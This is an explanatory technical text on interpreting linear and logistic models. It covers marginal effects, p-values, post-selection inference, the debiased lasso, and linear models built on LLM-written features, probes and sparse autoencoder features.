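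Researchers also need to average over the right people. If doctors would give the drug only to patients in group A, the relevant effect is 0.257. *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome* (Curran, Meyer and Wu, 2026) recalculated the results of several published papers over the appropriate part of each sample and found statistically significant discrepancies.

Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, suggest a compromise for researchers who want a relative measure. They average the predicted probabilities once with everyone treated and once with nobody treated, then calculate one odds ratio from the two averages. In the drug trial, this odds ratio is 3.4, again whether or not the model includes the group.

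The choice of measure can affect a study's conclusions. Karlson and Jann compare how much more likely people are to finish college if their parents did, in the United States and Denmark, after adjusting for scores on a test of academic ability:

| Measure | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio among people with the same ability | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Marginal odds ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average marginal effect | 0.17 | 0.20 |

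Parents' education appears to matter more in the United States by the first measure, equally in both countries by the second, and more in Denmark by the third. None of the differences between the countries is statistically significant, but a reader who saw only one row could easily take that row as the answer.

Average marginal effects are a good default for describing a logistic regression to people who think in probabilities. Norton and Dowd make an exception for case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with a disease and compare them with people without it. The researchers choose how many of each to recruit, so the study data alone can't be used to estimate how common the disease is. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, shows that the odds ratio is collapsible in some of these studies, depending on how the researchers select the comparison group,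 because some designs make the odds ratio an estimate of a ratio of risks.

### Replacing the curve with a straight line

Dervovic and colleagues propose changing the model instead of the summary. Their linearised additive model takes the coefficients of a fitted logistic regression, divides them by about 5.2, and adds them up as probabilities:

Pr = ½ + (β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ) / 5.2

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. The number 5.2 minimizes the squared error between the logistic curve and this straight line with two flat ends. A coefficient of 1.61 becomes 1.61/5.2, or 0.31, so a one-unit rise in the feature adds 31 percentage points for anyone whose result stays between 0 and 1. Alice's risk goes from 0.08 to 0.39 and Bob's from 0.29 to 0.60. These differ a little from the logistic predictions, but Bob still becomes high-risk and Alice does not.

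The conversion requires no retraining and lowers AUC by almost nothing. On credit and bankruptcy data, the typical loss was 0.000 for logistic regression and 0.003 for two more flexible additive models. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. For logistic regression, the straight line keeps everyone in the same order except for ties at 0 and 1, so AUC could hardly fall much. The 24 datasets also came from only eight sources, and 13 were subsets of the Lending Club data. On most of those 13, logistic regression did little better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

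The more serious problem is worse calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it predicts with a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew by about 0.005, and the largest gap by about 0.03. Those increases are small, but linearising turns every logistic prediction below about 0.07 into exactly 0 and every one above about 0.93 into exactly 1. On the Lending Club data, this happened to around 80% of predictions from the more flexible models. For a lender whose customers mostly have default risks between 1% and 6%, a linearised model would be useless for setting interest rates.

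Linearising does not make coefficients comparable between models either. In the drug trial, it would divide the logistic coefficient by 5.2, so the result would still differ between models: 0.31 with the group included and 0.24 without it.

### Whether people can predict what a model will do

Dervovic and colleagues tested the two kinds of model on AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, JPMorgan. They invited 101 people and analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the training examples and enough of the questions. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the coefficients of a two-feature logistic regression and its linearised version, along with one set of inputs and the resulting outputs. They then had to say whether a given change to one input would raise or lower each model's output, and by roughly how much.

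Participants did well on direction with both models, since the sign of the coefficient shows it. The linearised model had a small advantage, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points. On magnitude, its advantage was between 23 and 50 points. The most common answer for the logistic model was "don't know", even though participants only had to choose among 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Only one person chose the logistic model as easier to use, 13 chose the linearised one, and the rest chose neither.

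The participants came from one firm, and those who volunteered and finished may differ from those who did not. More importantly, nobody told the participants what kind of model they were looking at. They had to infer the rule from three training examples, which is much easier for a straight line than for a curve. Someone who knew that the model was a logistic regression could have calculated the answer exactly, as in the example of Alice. The study shows that experts don't recognise the logistic curve from its coefficients, but it doesn't measure how well they would do if they knew the formula, or how much the linearised version would help with more than two features.

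*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing coefficients helps people when the model is linear and there is no logistic curve to account for. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw the coefficients or did not. The predictions on ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

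People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-feature model did worse than people who saw none. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this confused some participants.

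People understood the simple model better but did not follow its predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, they would have made better estimates by accepting the model's prediction.

Visible coefficients also made it harder for people to notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who did not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. In a fourth, participants saw the model first again, and the difference returned except among those who were told that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The coefficients probably distracted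 people from the apartment itself.

These participants were not experts, and they all worked on one pricing task, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The coefficients also helped the researchers design the test. From the coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom, they realised that the model would misprice a small apartment with too many bathrooms.

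## What p-values and confidence intervals show

A linear model's predictions depend on its coefficients, not on their p-values. In the diabetes model for the Pima women, the coefficient for a previous pregnancy has a p-value of 0.273, but the model still multiplies the predicted odds by exp(−0.468), or 0.63, for every woman who has been pregnant. It uses the coefficient for blood pressure, which has a p-value of 0.004, in the same way.

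The p-value depends on how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample if the model's assumptions held. If someone accidentally entered each of the 200 women into the data four times, the fitted coefficients and the predictions would stay the same. But the software would assume it had 800 independent women, so it would halve the standard errors and wrongly lower the p-value for pregnancy from 0.273 to 0.028.

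### Significant features that hardly matter

A large sample can make a tiny effect highly significant even when the analysis is correct. Suppose we fit a linear regression with one feature to a million examples, and both the feature and the outcome have a standard deviation of one. A coefficient of 0.005 has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.001, so z is about 5 and the p-value is less than one in a million. Yet the feature explains only 0.005², or 0.0025%, of the variance in the outcome. Someone two standard deviations above average on this feature gets a prediction only 0.02 standard deviations higher than someone two below.

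In linear regression, a feature whose coefficient is t standard errors from zero explains a share t²/(t² + n − p − 1) of the variance that the other features leave unexplained. If it is the only feature, a t of 5 means it explains 20% of the variance with 100 examples, 0.25% with 10,000 and 0.0025% with a million. A p-value is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of importance without knowing the sample size.

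A feature that explains only 0.0025% of the variance can still be useful if there are many like it. The variants in the largest genetic score for height each explain only slightly more than that on average, but together they explain 40%.

### Useful features with large p-values

When features are strongly correlated with each other, none of them may be significant individually even though together they predict the outcome. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.6 with the outcome, and there are 50 examples. Each gets a standardised coefficient of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.37, so neither is close to significant. But together they explain 37% of the variance in the outcome, and a joint test of both coefficients gives a p-value of 0.00002.

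Each p-value tests what one feature adds to a model that already contains the other. Dropping either feature lowers R² only from 0.37 to 0.36, but dropping both because neither is significant would remove all of the model's predictive power.

The blog post *Exploring the intricacies of confounding and suppression effects in linear regression* constructs the opposite case, also with 50 examples, in which the two features have a correlation of −0.999 with each other and only 0.01 with the outcome.

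| Correlation between the features | p-value of each feature alone | p-value of each in the joint model | Joint R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.000004 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| −0.999 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the two features nearly cancel when added, and the small remainder predicts the outcome. A p-value therefore applies to a feature only within a particular model, and adding or removing another feature can change it greatly.

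A cut-off of 0.05 is also too strict for choosing features to improve predictions. By the earlier formula for least squares, adding an independent feature helps if its true coefficient is more than about one standard error from zero. A feature at that limit gets a p-value below 0.05 in only 17% of samples, and a feature at two standard errors does in about half. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach*, a study of biomedical pain data, describes regressions that predicted moderately well even though their coefficients were often not significant.

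### Logistic regression with 800 features

For linear regression with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the standard p-values are exact even when the number of predictors, p, is nearly as large as the sample size, n. The confidence intervals get wide but remain valid. For logistic regression, the standard p-values and intervals are approximations that work when n is much larger than p. "High-dimensional" here means that n/p is too small for these approximations to work.

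Sur and Candès show that the approximation can fail badly. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent Gaussian features, or five examples per feature, which is safe by some rules of thumb. The signal was fairly strong, with about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989.

The estimated coefficients were about 1.5 times too large on average. With a different set of true coefficients, the estimates for features whose true coefficient was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75 across samples, while the classical formula gives 2.66. The software's standard errors for one such feature varied between samples but stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 runs. The theory predicts the same inflation and spread for both sets of coefficients, because they depend only on p/n and the overall strength of the signal.

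The p-values, which came from a test comparing the likelihood with and without the feature, were too small as a result. In the simulation with the spread of 4.75, half of the 800 features had no effect, which gives these expected numbers of false findings:

| p-value below | Share of useless features | Expected false findings among 400 | If p-values were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.77% | 43 | 20 |
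| 1% | 3.34% | 13 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.63% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.5 | 0.04 |

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false findings, but the actual number then differs from the expected number by a larger factor. This is a problem for genetics and other fields that test many features and therefore rely on very small p-values.

The inflated coefficients also make predictions overconfident. For a new case with a true probability of 0.80 (log-odds of 1.39), the inflation alone raises the predicted log-odds to 2.08 and the predicted probability to 0.89. Random errors in the 800 coefficients add a standard deviation of about 2.1 to the log-odds, so about a third of such cases get a predicted probability below 0.49 or above 0.98.

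With ten examples per feature instead of five, the coefficients are still 17% too large. Sur and Candès correct the p-values by dividing the test statistic by a factor that depends on the ratio of features to examples and the strength of the signal. In a simulation with 4,000 examples and 400 features, the corrected p-values of useless features were below 1% in 1.00% of cases. To estimate the signal strength, they fit the model to smaller and smaller random subsamples until the two classes become perfectly separable, which happens sooner when the signal is strong.

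Their theory assumes independent Gaussian features, although it worked in simulations with features that imitate genetic variants. Later work extended the theory to correlated Gaussian features. Sterzinger derives similar corrections for the penalised logistic regression that moves each outcome slightly away from 0 or 1. The corrected z-statistics can be used even when most coefficients are nonzero, but only if p is smaller than n.

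### A guarantee for any features and any coefficients

These corrections rely on large samples and on assumptions about how the features are distributed. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, ask what can be guaranteed without either. They consider the log-likelihood ratio for all the coefficients together, which is how far the log-likelihood of the true coefficients falls below that of the best fit. With at least three features, the level that this ratio exceeds with probability δ is, in the worst case, of the order

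p log(en/p) + log(1/δ)

where e is about 2.718. The classical theory gives p + log(1/δ), so the price of a guarantee for every possible set of features is the factor log(en/p). For Gaussian features, the factor disappears. This doesn't contradict Sur and Candès, because "of the order" leaves room for a constant multiple, and a constant multiple is enough to spoil a p-value.

The result also gives a confidence region, which contains every set of coefficients whose log-likelihood is within p log(en/p) + log(1/δ) of the best. If the logistic model is correct, the region includes the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the classes are perfectly separable and no set of coefficients reaches the best log-likelihood.

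But the region can be very large. With 4,000 examples, 800 features and 95% confidence, it includes every set of coefficients whose log-likelihood is within about 2,090 of the maximum, compared with about 433 under the classical theory. Setting every coefficient to zero lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4,000 × log 2, or about 2,773. The region therefore rules out the possibility that no feature matters only if setting them all to zero lowers the log-likelihood by at least three quarters of this bound. It is also a joint region for all 800 coefficients, and would give very wide intervals for single ones.

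Chardon and colleagues also find that, for Gaussian features that have no effect, the classical approximation for the joint test works only if p^1.5/n is close to zero, so a small p/n is not enough. With 4,000 examples, p^1.5/n is 0.09 for 50 features and 5.7 for 800.

### Testing features chosen from the same data

All of these results assume that the analyst chose the features before looking at the outcomes. In practice, analysts often use the data to choose the features and then compute p-values from the same data, which statisticians call double dipping.

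In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 uncorrelated, useless features, the chosen feature has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of having a p-value below 0.05. The p-value formula applies to a feature picked in advance, but this feature was picked because its estimate happened to be extreme.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulate building a classical 90% interval for whichever of several candidates has the largest estimate. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of samples when there were no real effects, in 78% with medium effects and in 89% with strong ones. Selection does little harm when the best candidate's effect is so much larger than the others that it would have the largest estimate in almost every sample.

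A common remedy is to widen every interval to allow for the number of candidates. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none. The widened 90% intervals covered the selected candidate's true effect in 98% of all samples, but in only 81% of those where the wrong candidate was selected. The classical intervals never covered it in those samples. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer methods that achieve the stated coverage for each possible selection, though they accept that overall coverage may be a more realistic goal when this stricter requirement makes intervals too wide to be useful.

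### Data splitting

The simplest such method uses one part of the data to choose the features and the rest to fit the model and compute the intervals. The classical formulas apply to the rest because it played no role in the choice. The researcher can choose features in any way, even by looking at plots, as long as the examples in the two parts are independent.

Splitting the data leaves less for each step. If each step gets half the examples, selection is less reliable and standard errors are about 1.4 times as large as with the full sample. The classical formulas also have to be accurate on the half used for testing. If a researcher with 4,000 examples selects 400 features for a logistic regression, that half has only five examples per feature, and the problem that Sur and Candès found returns.

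An interval from data splitting is for the coefficient in the selected model, which may differ from the one in the full model. In the earlier example of two entrance tests, the first test's coefficient is 0.79 when both tests are in the model and 0.60 when it is alone. If the selection step keeps only the first test, the interval is for the coefficient of 0.60.

### Exact selective inference

A second approach uses all the data for both steps and corrects for the selection mathematically. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) works out which outcomes would have led the lasso to the same choice, then calculates the distribution of the estimates over those outcomes alone.

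With uncorrelated features, the lasso keeps a feature if its least-squares coefficient exceeds a threshold in absolute value. If the threshold is two standard errors, every positive estimate the lasso keeps is above 2, so its distribution is a normal curve with everything below 2 cut off. The table shows which true values are compatible with different estimates, in standard errors.

| Estimate | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval corrected for selection |
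|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 | −34.8 to 3.1 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |

An estimate of 4 needs little correction, but an estimate of 2.1 gives almost no evidence against low true values. Even a strongly negative coefficient would usually give an estimate just above 2 in the rare samples where the feature was selected. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals corrected for selection have infinite average width. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2018) attributes part of the width to conditioning on more than necessary, which makes the intervals wider than use of the lasso requires.

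The standard version of lasso selective inference assumes normal errors and a penalty λ fixed in advance. Cross-validation violates the second assumption because it uses the outcomes to choose λ. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters. With λ chosen by cross-validation, the 90% intervals typically covered their targets about 87% of the time in simple simulations with four features, and close to 90% of the time in more realistic ones with 17. But 26% of the realistic runs gave unstable intervals, some infinite, usually because the lasso had barely included a weak feature.

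Kammer and colleagues also predicted body fat in 251 men from 13 features, such as age, height and abdomen size. The lasso kept eleven features, but only the selective 90% intervals for abdomen size, wrist size, age and height excluded zero. With a more cautious method that protects against every possible way of selecting features, only the intervals for abdomen and wrist size excluded zero. The other features may still improve the predictions, since the body measurements are strongly correlated and their coefficients are hard to estimate separately.

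Some methods compromise between splitting and exact inference. Data carving chooses features with part of the data, as splitting does, but computes the intervals from all of it, using the data's distribution conditional on the selection. Neufeld and colleagues report that this gives more powerful tests than splitting, though software for it is scarce. Data thinning adds artificial noise to divide each outcome into two independent pieces, which is easy for normal outcomes with a known variance. Logistic regression is harder, and *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) notes that the conditions required for one recent result of this kind do not hold for it.

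### The debiased lasso

The debiased lasso takes the lasso's estimates and tries to undo the shrinkage. Leaving out the intercept for simplicity, the version in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (2013) is

β̂ᵈ = β̂ + (1/n) M Xᵀ(Y − Xβ̂)

where β̂ is the lasso estimate and M is an approximate inverse of the features' covariance matrix. The term in brackets is what the lasso failed to explain. If that remainder still rises and falls with a feature, the lasso probably shrank the feature's coefficient too much, and the formula adds the missing part back.

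With uncorrelated features of variance one, M can be the identity matrix. In the earlier lasso example, feature A had a least-squares coefficient of 5.0 and a lasso coefficient of 3.5. Its covariance with the remainder is 1.5, so the correction brings the coefficient back to 5.0. Feature C's coefficient goes from 0 back to 1.5. The corrected model is no longer sparse and predicts as badly as least squares, so people normally use the lasso coefficients β̂ for predictions and the corrected coefficients β̂ᵈ only for intervals.

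Unlike least squares, the debiased lasso can still work if p exceeds n, because it starts from a reasonable sparse estimate. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (Smith, 2026) explains that its error is the sum of normally distributed noise and a leftover bias. The intervals are valid if the bias is much smaller than the noise, which requires the number of features with nonzero coefficients to be far below √n/log p. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, √n/log p is only 3.4. *Debiasing the Lasso* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) proves that the number need only be far below n/(log p)², or about 12 here, if the features are Gaussian and the researcher knows their covariance matrix. These limits leave out constants, so they are only a rough guide, but a method that needs so few relevant features is poorly suited to a trait like height, which many genetic variants affect.

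When Smith repeated some of the original simulations, coverage was reliable and false positives were controlled. Results were less favourable in *Inference in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2021), where every pair of simulated features had the same correlation, violating an assumption behind one version of the method. The intervals did well for features with no effect but worse for those with real effects, which are usually the ones of interest.

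Corrected estimates can also fail in logistic regression. In *A Revisit to De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models* (2020), with 300 examples and 500 features, the corrected estimate's bias grew almost in proportion to the true coefficient. Xia, Nan and Li (2021), in *De-biased Lasso for Generalized Linear Models with A Diverging Number of Covariates*, found that confidence intervals had poor coverage even with fewer features than examples. In their data on 297 non-smokers, with 103 genetic variants and four demographic features, ordinary logistic regression gave one variant a coefficient of −19.64 with a 95% interval from −6,705 to 6,666.

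Xia and colleagues improve the debiased lasso by inverting the relevant matrix directly instead of assuming that most entries of its inverse are zero. The confidence intervals had good coverage in their simulations. Their proof assumes that p²/n is close to zero, but it is about 39 for the non-smokers, so only the simulations support using the method for that group.

More recent work makes debiasing easier to apply. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Inference for High-Dimensional Regression Models Based on Profile M-Estimation*, fix the coefficient of interest at several nearby values, refit the penalised model each time, and use the change in fit to calculate the correction. This avoids deriving a new formula for each kind of model, and in simulations it gave coverage close to the intended level with much less computation. Earlier methods assume independent examples, but Miles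 and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference in high-dimensional logistic regression under tensor network dependence*, extend debiasing to people who influence one another, such as members of a social network.

### Choosing between the three methods

Schemet and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models*, point out that these methods estimate different quantities, so comparing their intervals directly can be misleading.

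| Method | The interval covers | Main assumptions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | The coefficient in the selected model | Independent halves, and enough data in the second for the classical formulas | Less data for each step |
| Exact selective inference | The coefficient in the selected model | A known selection rule and a penalty fixed in advance; normal errors in the standard version | Sometimes extremely wide intervals |
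| Debiased lasso | The coefficient in the full model | Few relevant features and a good approximate inverse of the covariance matrix | Biased if too many features matter |

The debiased lasso also doesn't correct for selective reporting. It gives an interval for every feature, whether or not the lasso kept it. If a researcher computes 1,000 of these 95% intervals and publishes only those that exclude zero, far more than 5% of the published ones may miss the true coefficient.

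Schemet and Friedrich-Welz compared the methods on Cox models, in which a weighted sum determines how quickly an event such as death tends to occur. According to their preprint, data splitting and the debiased lasso had coverage close to the intended level in most settings, and the debiased lasso gave the shortest intervals. Exact inference was sensitive to cross-validation. Kammer and colleagues, who did not test the debiased lasso, recommend exact inference in most cases and splitting for those who value simplicity. But exact intervals were often unstable in their simulations, so splitting seems the better default when data are plentiful, partly because its assumptions are the easiest to check.

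### What an interval covers when the model is wrong

If no weighted sum matches the true relationship, there are no true coefficients in the usual sense. Confidence intervals can still cover the coefficients of the weighted sum that best fits the sampled population, but those coefficients can differ in another population.

In the earlier example, where risk is proportional to (age − 40)², the best line is flat for patients spread evenly from 20 to 60 but slopes upwards for those spread evenly from 30 to 70. If one clinic sees the first group and another sees the second, with enough patients their confidence intervals for the slope will be narrow and will not overlap. Each interval is correct for the best line through that clinic's patients, but neither shows that the relationship is curved.

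The usual standard error is also wrong here, because the line's errors are larger at some ages than at others. For the first clinic, if age determines risk exactly, the slope varies about 25% more between samples than the formula implies, and a nominal 95% interval contains the best slope in only about 88% of large samples. "Robust" or "sandwich" standard errors, which allow the size of the errors to vary with the features, correct this in large samples, but they don't make the line a better description of risk.

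More data doesn't remove confounding. If a model of lung cancer left out smoking, the confidence interval for the coefficient on carrying a lighter would exclude zero by a wide margin in a large enough study.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Machine Learning and Inference in High-Dimensional Binary Classification via Repro Samples*, study the case where the model may be wrong and its features must be selected from many candidates. They allow any relationship between the features and a yes-or-no outcome, with p much larger than n. Their target is the logistic regression (or similar model) with at most s features that classifies the most cases correctly in the population. Once those features are fixed, the target coefficients maximise the expected log-likelihood.

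The method treats each outcome as the result of a weighted sum of the features plus noise. If researchers knew the noise in their sample, they could search for the small model that reproduces the outcomes. Since they don't, they generate many sets of artificial noise and run the search for each. Some sets should be close enough to the real noise to lead to the right features, so the list of candidate models contains the best one with high probability. Researchers can then test the coefficients in each candidate.

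When several small models do about equally well, reporting a list of candidates is more honest than reporting a single selected model. The guarantee still holds only if the best set of features can be distinguished from other sets, which is difficult when some features are near-duplicates. The meaning of a zero coefficient also depends on the true relationship. If that relationship is a sparse logistic regression, zero means that the feature has no direct effect on the outcome. Otherwise, zero means only that the feature is less useful for classification than those in the best small model, and the feature may still be strongly associated with the outcome.

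## Linear models built on learned or written features

If a weighted sum of the raw inputs misses the pattern, another program can compute better features and leave the weighted sum as the last step, as convolution did for CIFAR-10. The model becomes

score = β₀ + β₁f₁(x) + β₂f₂(x) + … + βₖfₖ(x)

where x is the raw input and each f is a feature computed from it. How much the coefficient βⱼ tells a reader depends on fⱼ, which can be anything from two lines of code to the output of a network with billions of parameters.

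### Features written as code

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DNA and RNA. One of its tasks concerns Polycomb proteins, which silence genes by placing a chemical mark on the proteins that DNA wraps around. After researchers removed a drug that had blocked the mark in mouse cells, the mark returned quickly at some sites and slowly at others. The models had to use 200 letters of DNA to distinguish the two kinds of site.

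The most direct features are 800 yes-or-no values that record whether a given letter (A, C, G or T) is at a given position. Models using only these features reached an AUC of 0.64, while the best model with ten richer features reached 0.87. The density of CG pairs (a C followed by a G) alone gave an AUC of 0.84.

A CG pair is informative wherever it occurs, like the word *excellent* in a film review. In terms of positions, the number of pairs is

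C₁G₂ + C₂G₃ + … + C₁₉₉G₂₀₀

where C₁ is 1 if the first letter is a C, G₂ is 1 if the second is a G, and so on. This is a sum of 199 interactions, so a weighted sum of positions cannot represent it. Counting the pairs in advance turns all 199 products into one feature. The limit of ten features probably hurt the positional models too, because ten indicators cover at most ten of the 200 positions.

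A program can simply list some features, such as the counts of all 5,460 possible strings of one to six letters. For more complicated ones, SeqMaestro asks a language model to write short Python functions. One of these functions computes

(number of CG pairs × length) / (number of Cs × number of Gs)

A stretch of 200 letters with 50 Cs, 50 Gs and 10 CG pairs gets 0.8, meaning it has 20% fewer CG pairs than a random ordering of the same letters would have on average. The language model only proposes features, and fixed statistical procedures select which ones to keep.

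### Which of these results come from linear models

An additive model, rather than a linear one, achieved the AUC of 0.87. The linear results come mostly from other tasks. In the table, "splicing" means predicting whether the protein PTBP1 makes cells include or skip a segment of RNA. "Pausing" means finding where the enzyme that copies genes into RNA pauses, and "brain or limb" means predicting which of these embryonic tissues a stretch of DNA is accessible in.

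| Task | Readable model | Features | AUC | Boosted trees, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycomb sites | Additive | 10 | 0.867 | 0.858 |
| Splicing | Additive | 10 | 0.875 | 0.857 |
| Pausing | Additive | 10 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Pausing | Linear | All it selected | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Brain or limb | Linear | 10 | 0.742 | 0.833 |
| Brain or limb | Linear | All it selected | 0.831 | 0.833 |

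Without a limit on size, the linear models came within 0.003 of boosted trees on both tasks, so modeling curves and interactions added almost nothing given these features. Cutting the brain-or-limb model to ten features lowered its AUC by 0.09, so the size limit caused that loss, not the use of a weighted sum.

In a second run on splicing, a ten-feature linear model reached 0.878, compared with 0.656 for the best ten-feature model limited to positions and short strings. The additive model reached 0.875, which is effectively a tie with 0.878 because there were only 178 test cases. In this run, Saveliev and colleagues did not tell the language model which protein was involved. Only 6 of the 3,569 features it proposed mentioned a protein of that family, so it probably did not just repeat the published research on PTBP1.

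### What a coefficient on a written feature means

SeqMaestro standardises its features, so each coefficient in these classifiers is the change in log-odds per standard deviation of its feature. The largest coefficient in the second splicing run belongs to the difference in CU content before and after the segment, where C and U are letters of RNA. Anyone can check what the code counts, but another feature in the same model counts the string UCUU, which contains CU, so it is hard to raise one while holding the other fixed. Language models can easily write many overlapping features like these, and the coefficients are then hard to interpret separately, as with two similar entrance tests.

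Trying thousands of features can also produce chance findings. SeqMaestro therefore applies stability selection, then checks whether each feature is associated with the outcome in sequences set aside from the start and whether removing it lowers the model's accuracy. A suppressor variable could fail the association check but pass the accuracy check.

A feature that passes every check may still be a proxy for something unmeasured, as Saveliev and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the readable models associated Gs just before a site with pausing, and an experiment tested this link. Researchers inserted a 377-letter stretch without Gs near the start of a human gene, and pausing almost disappeared within it. Reversing the stretch put Gs back into the RNA copy, and pausing returned. This is much stronger evidence than a coefficient, although the experiment used only one gene and changed many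 positions at once.

A more accurate linear model can also be less informative. For the brain-or-limb task, Saveliev and colleagues tried features from AlphaGenome, a large neural network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. Logistic regression on ten of its predictions had an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.742 for ten sequence features, though AlphaGenome also used 16,384 letters of context around each site instead of 256. The sequence features included strings that resemble binding sites of proteins involved in brain development. The ten AlphaGenome features included none of those proteins, and some were for proteins found in almost every cell. The AlphaGenome features had clear names, but their values came from a network whose computation nobody can interpret.

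### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model, often a logistic regression, whose features are the internal activations of a neural network. To build one that detects harmful text, a researcher runs labelled texts through a language model, records one layer's activations for each text, and fits a logistic regression to predict the labels from those activations, leaving the language model unchanged.

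Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, passes 4,096 activations per token from layer to layer. A linear probe trained on one such set of activations from each of 500 labelled texts has about eight times as many features as examples, so it can almost certainly separate the training texts perfectly. It therefore needs a penalty on its coefficients and a test on new texts.

Good accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The individual coefficients are much less informative, because activation 2,760 has no obvious meaning and the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. If we rotated the axes, replacing the 4,096 activations with 4,096 weighted sums of them, ridge regression would make exactly the same predictions with different coefficients. Researchers therefore usually treat a probe's coefficients as a single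 direction in the space of activations.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Another approach is to convert the activations into features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. If h is the list of activations, the version in Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), *XNNTAB*, computes

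f = ReLU(Mh + b) and ĥ = Mᵀf

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses M and b so that ĥ is close to h while f stays sparse. A final layer with weights W then gives the class scores Wĥ, which equal (WMᵀ)f, so the scores are also a weighted sum of the learned features.

Elhadri and colleagues worked with small neural networks for tabular data, not language models. The last layer of an ordinary network is already a linear model on raw activations, so their results compare the two kinds of feature. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, with 1 being perfect.

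| Dataset | Logistic regression on the table | Linear layer on raw activations | Linear layer on sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

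The last two columns never differ by more than 0.008, as expected, because the sparse features can affect the scores only through ĥ, which approximates the raw activations. Nearly all the improvement over logistic regression comes from the network's activations. The sparse autoencoder is meant to make them readable, and how well it works depends on its features' names.

Elhadri and colleagues name each feature by searching for a simple rule that picks out training examples with high values. On the census data, one feature is high for 978 people, but its rule, "female, aged 18 or under, and working at most 24 hours a week", covers only 24% of them. Another feature's rule, roughly "unmarried, without a degree-level education and with limited capital gains", covers 76% of the people for whom that feature is high. Some features get no rule but still affect the prediction. The number of features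 a reader has to go through also varies, with about 3 active per prediction on the spam data and 115 on forest cover.

The name of a sparse feature therefore only approximates what activates it, even though the feature's weight is exact. Someone who took the young women's rule as the feature's whole meaning would misunderstand three quarters of the cases that strongly activate it.

### Why a predictive direction may have no effect

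Suppose two activations in a language model both equal 1 for French text and 0 for English text, and later layers use only the first to choose the language of the reply. A probe can identify the text's language perfectly from either one. Setting the first activation to 0 would make the model answer a French question in English, but setting the second to 0 would leave the reply in French.

Suppose later layers compute a score u·h, a weighted sum of the activations h with weights u. Moving the activations by an amount c along a probe's direction w changes that score by c(u·w), which is zero if u and w are at right angles. In the French example, ridge regression gives both activations equal coefficients. Moving along that direction changes the reply, even though only one of the two activations affects it. So a successful intervention shows that a probe's direction overlaps with one that affects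 the output, but not that the two are the same.

Researchers have run such interventions on single neurons. A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, and multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers called its output vector. It adds the result to the running total that passes to later layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and by what they add. Steering models with these neurons' output vectors changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so the vectors do affect what the models write.

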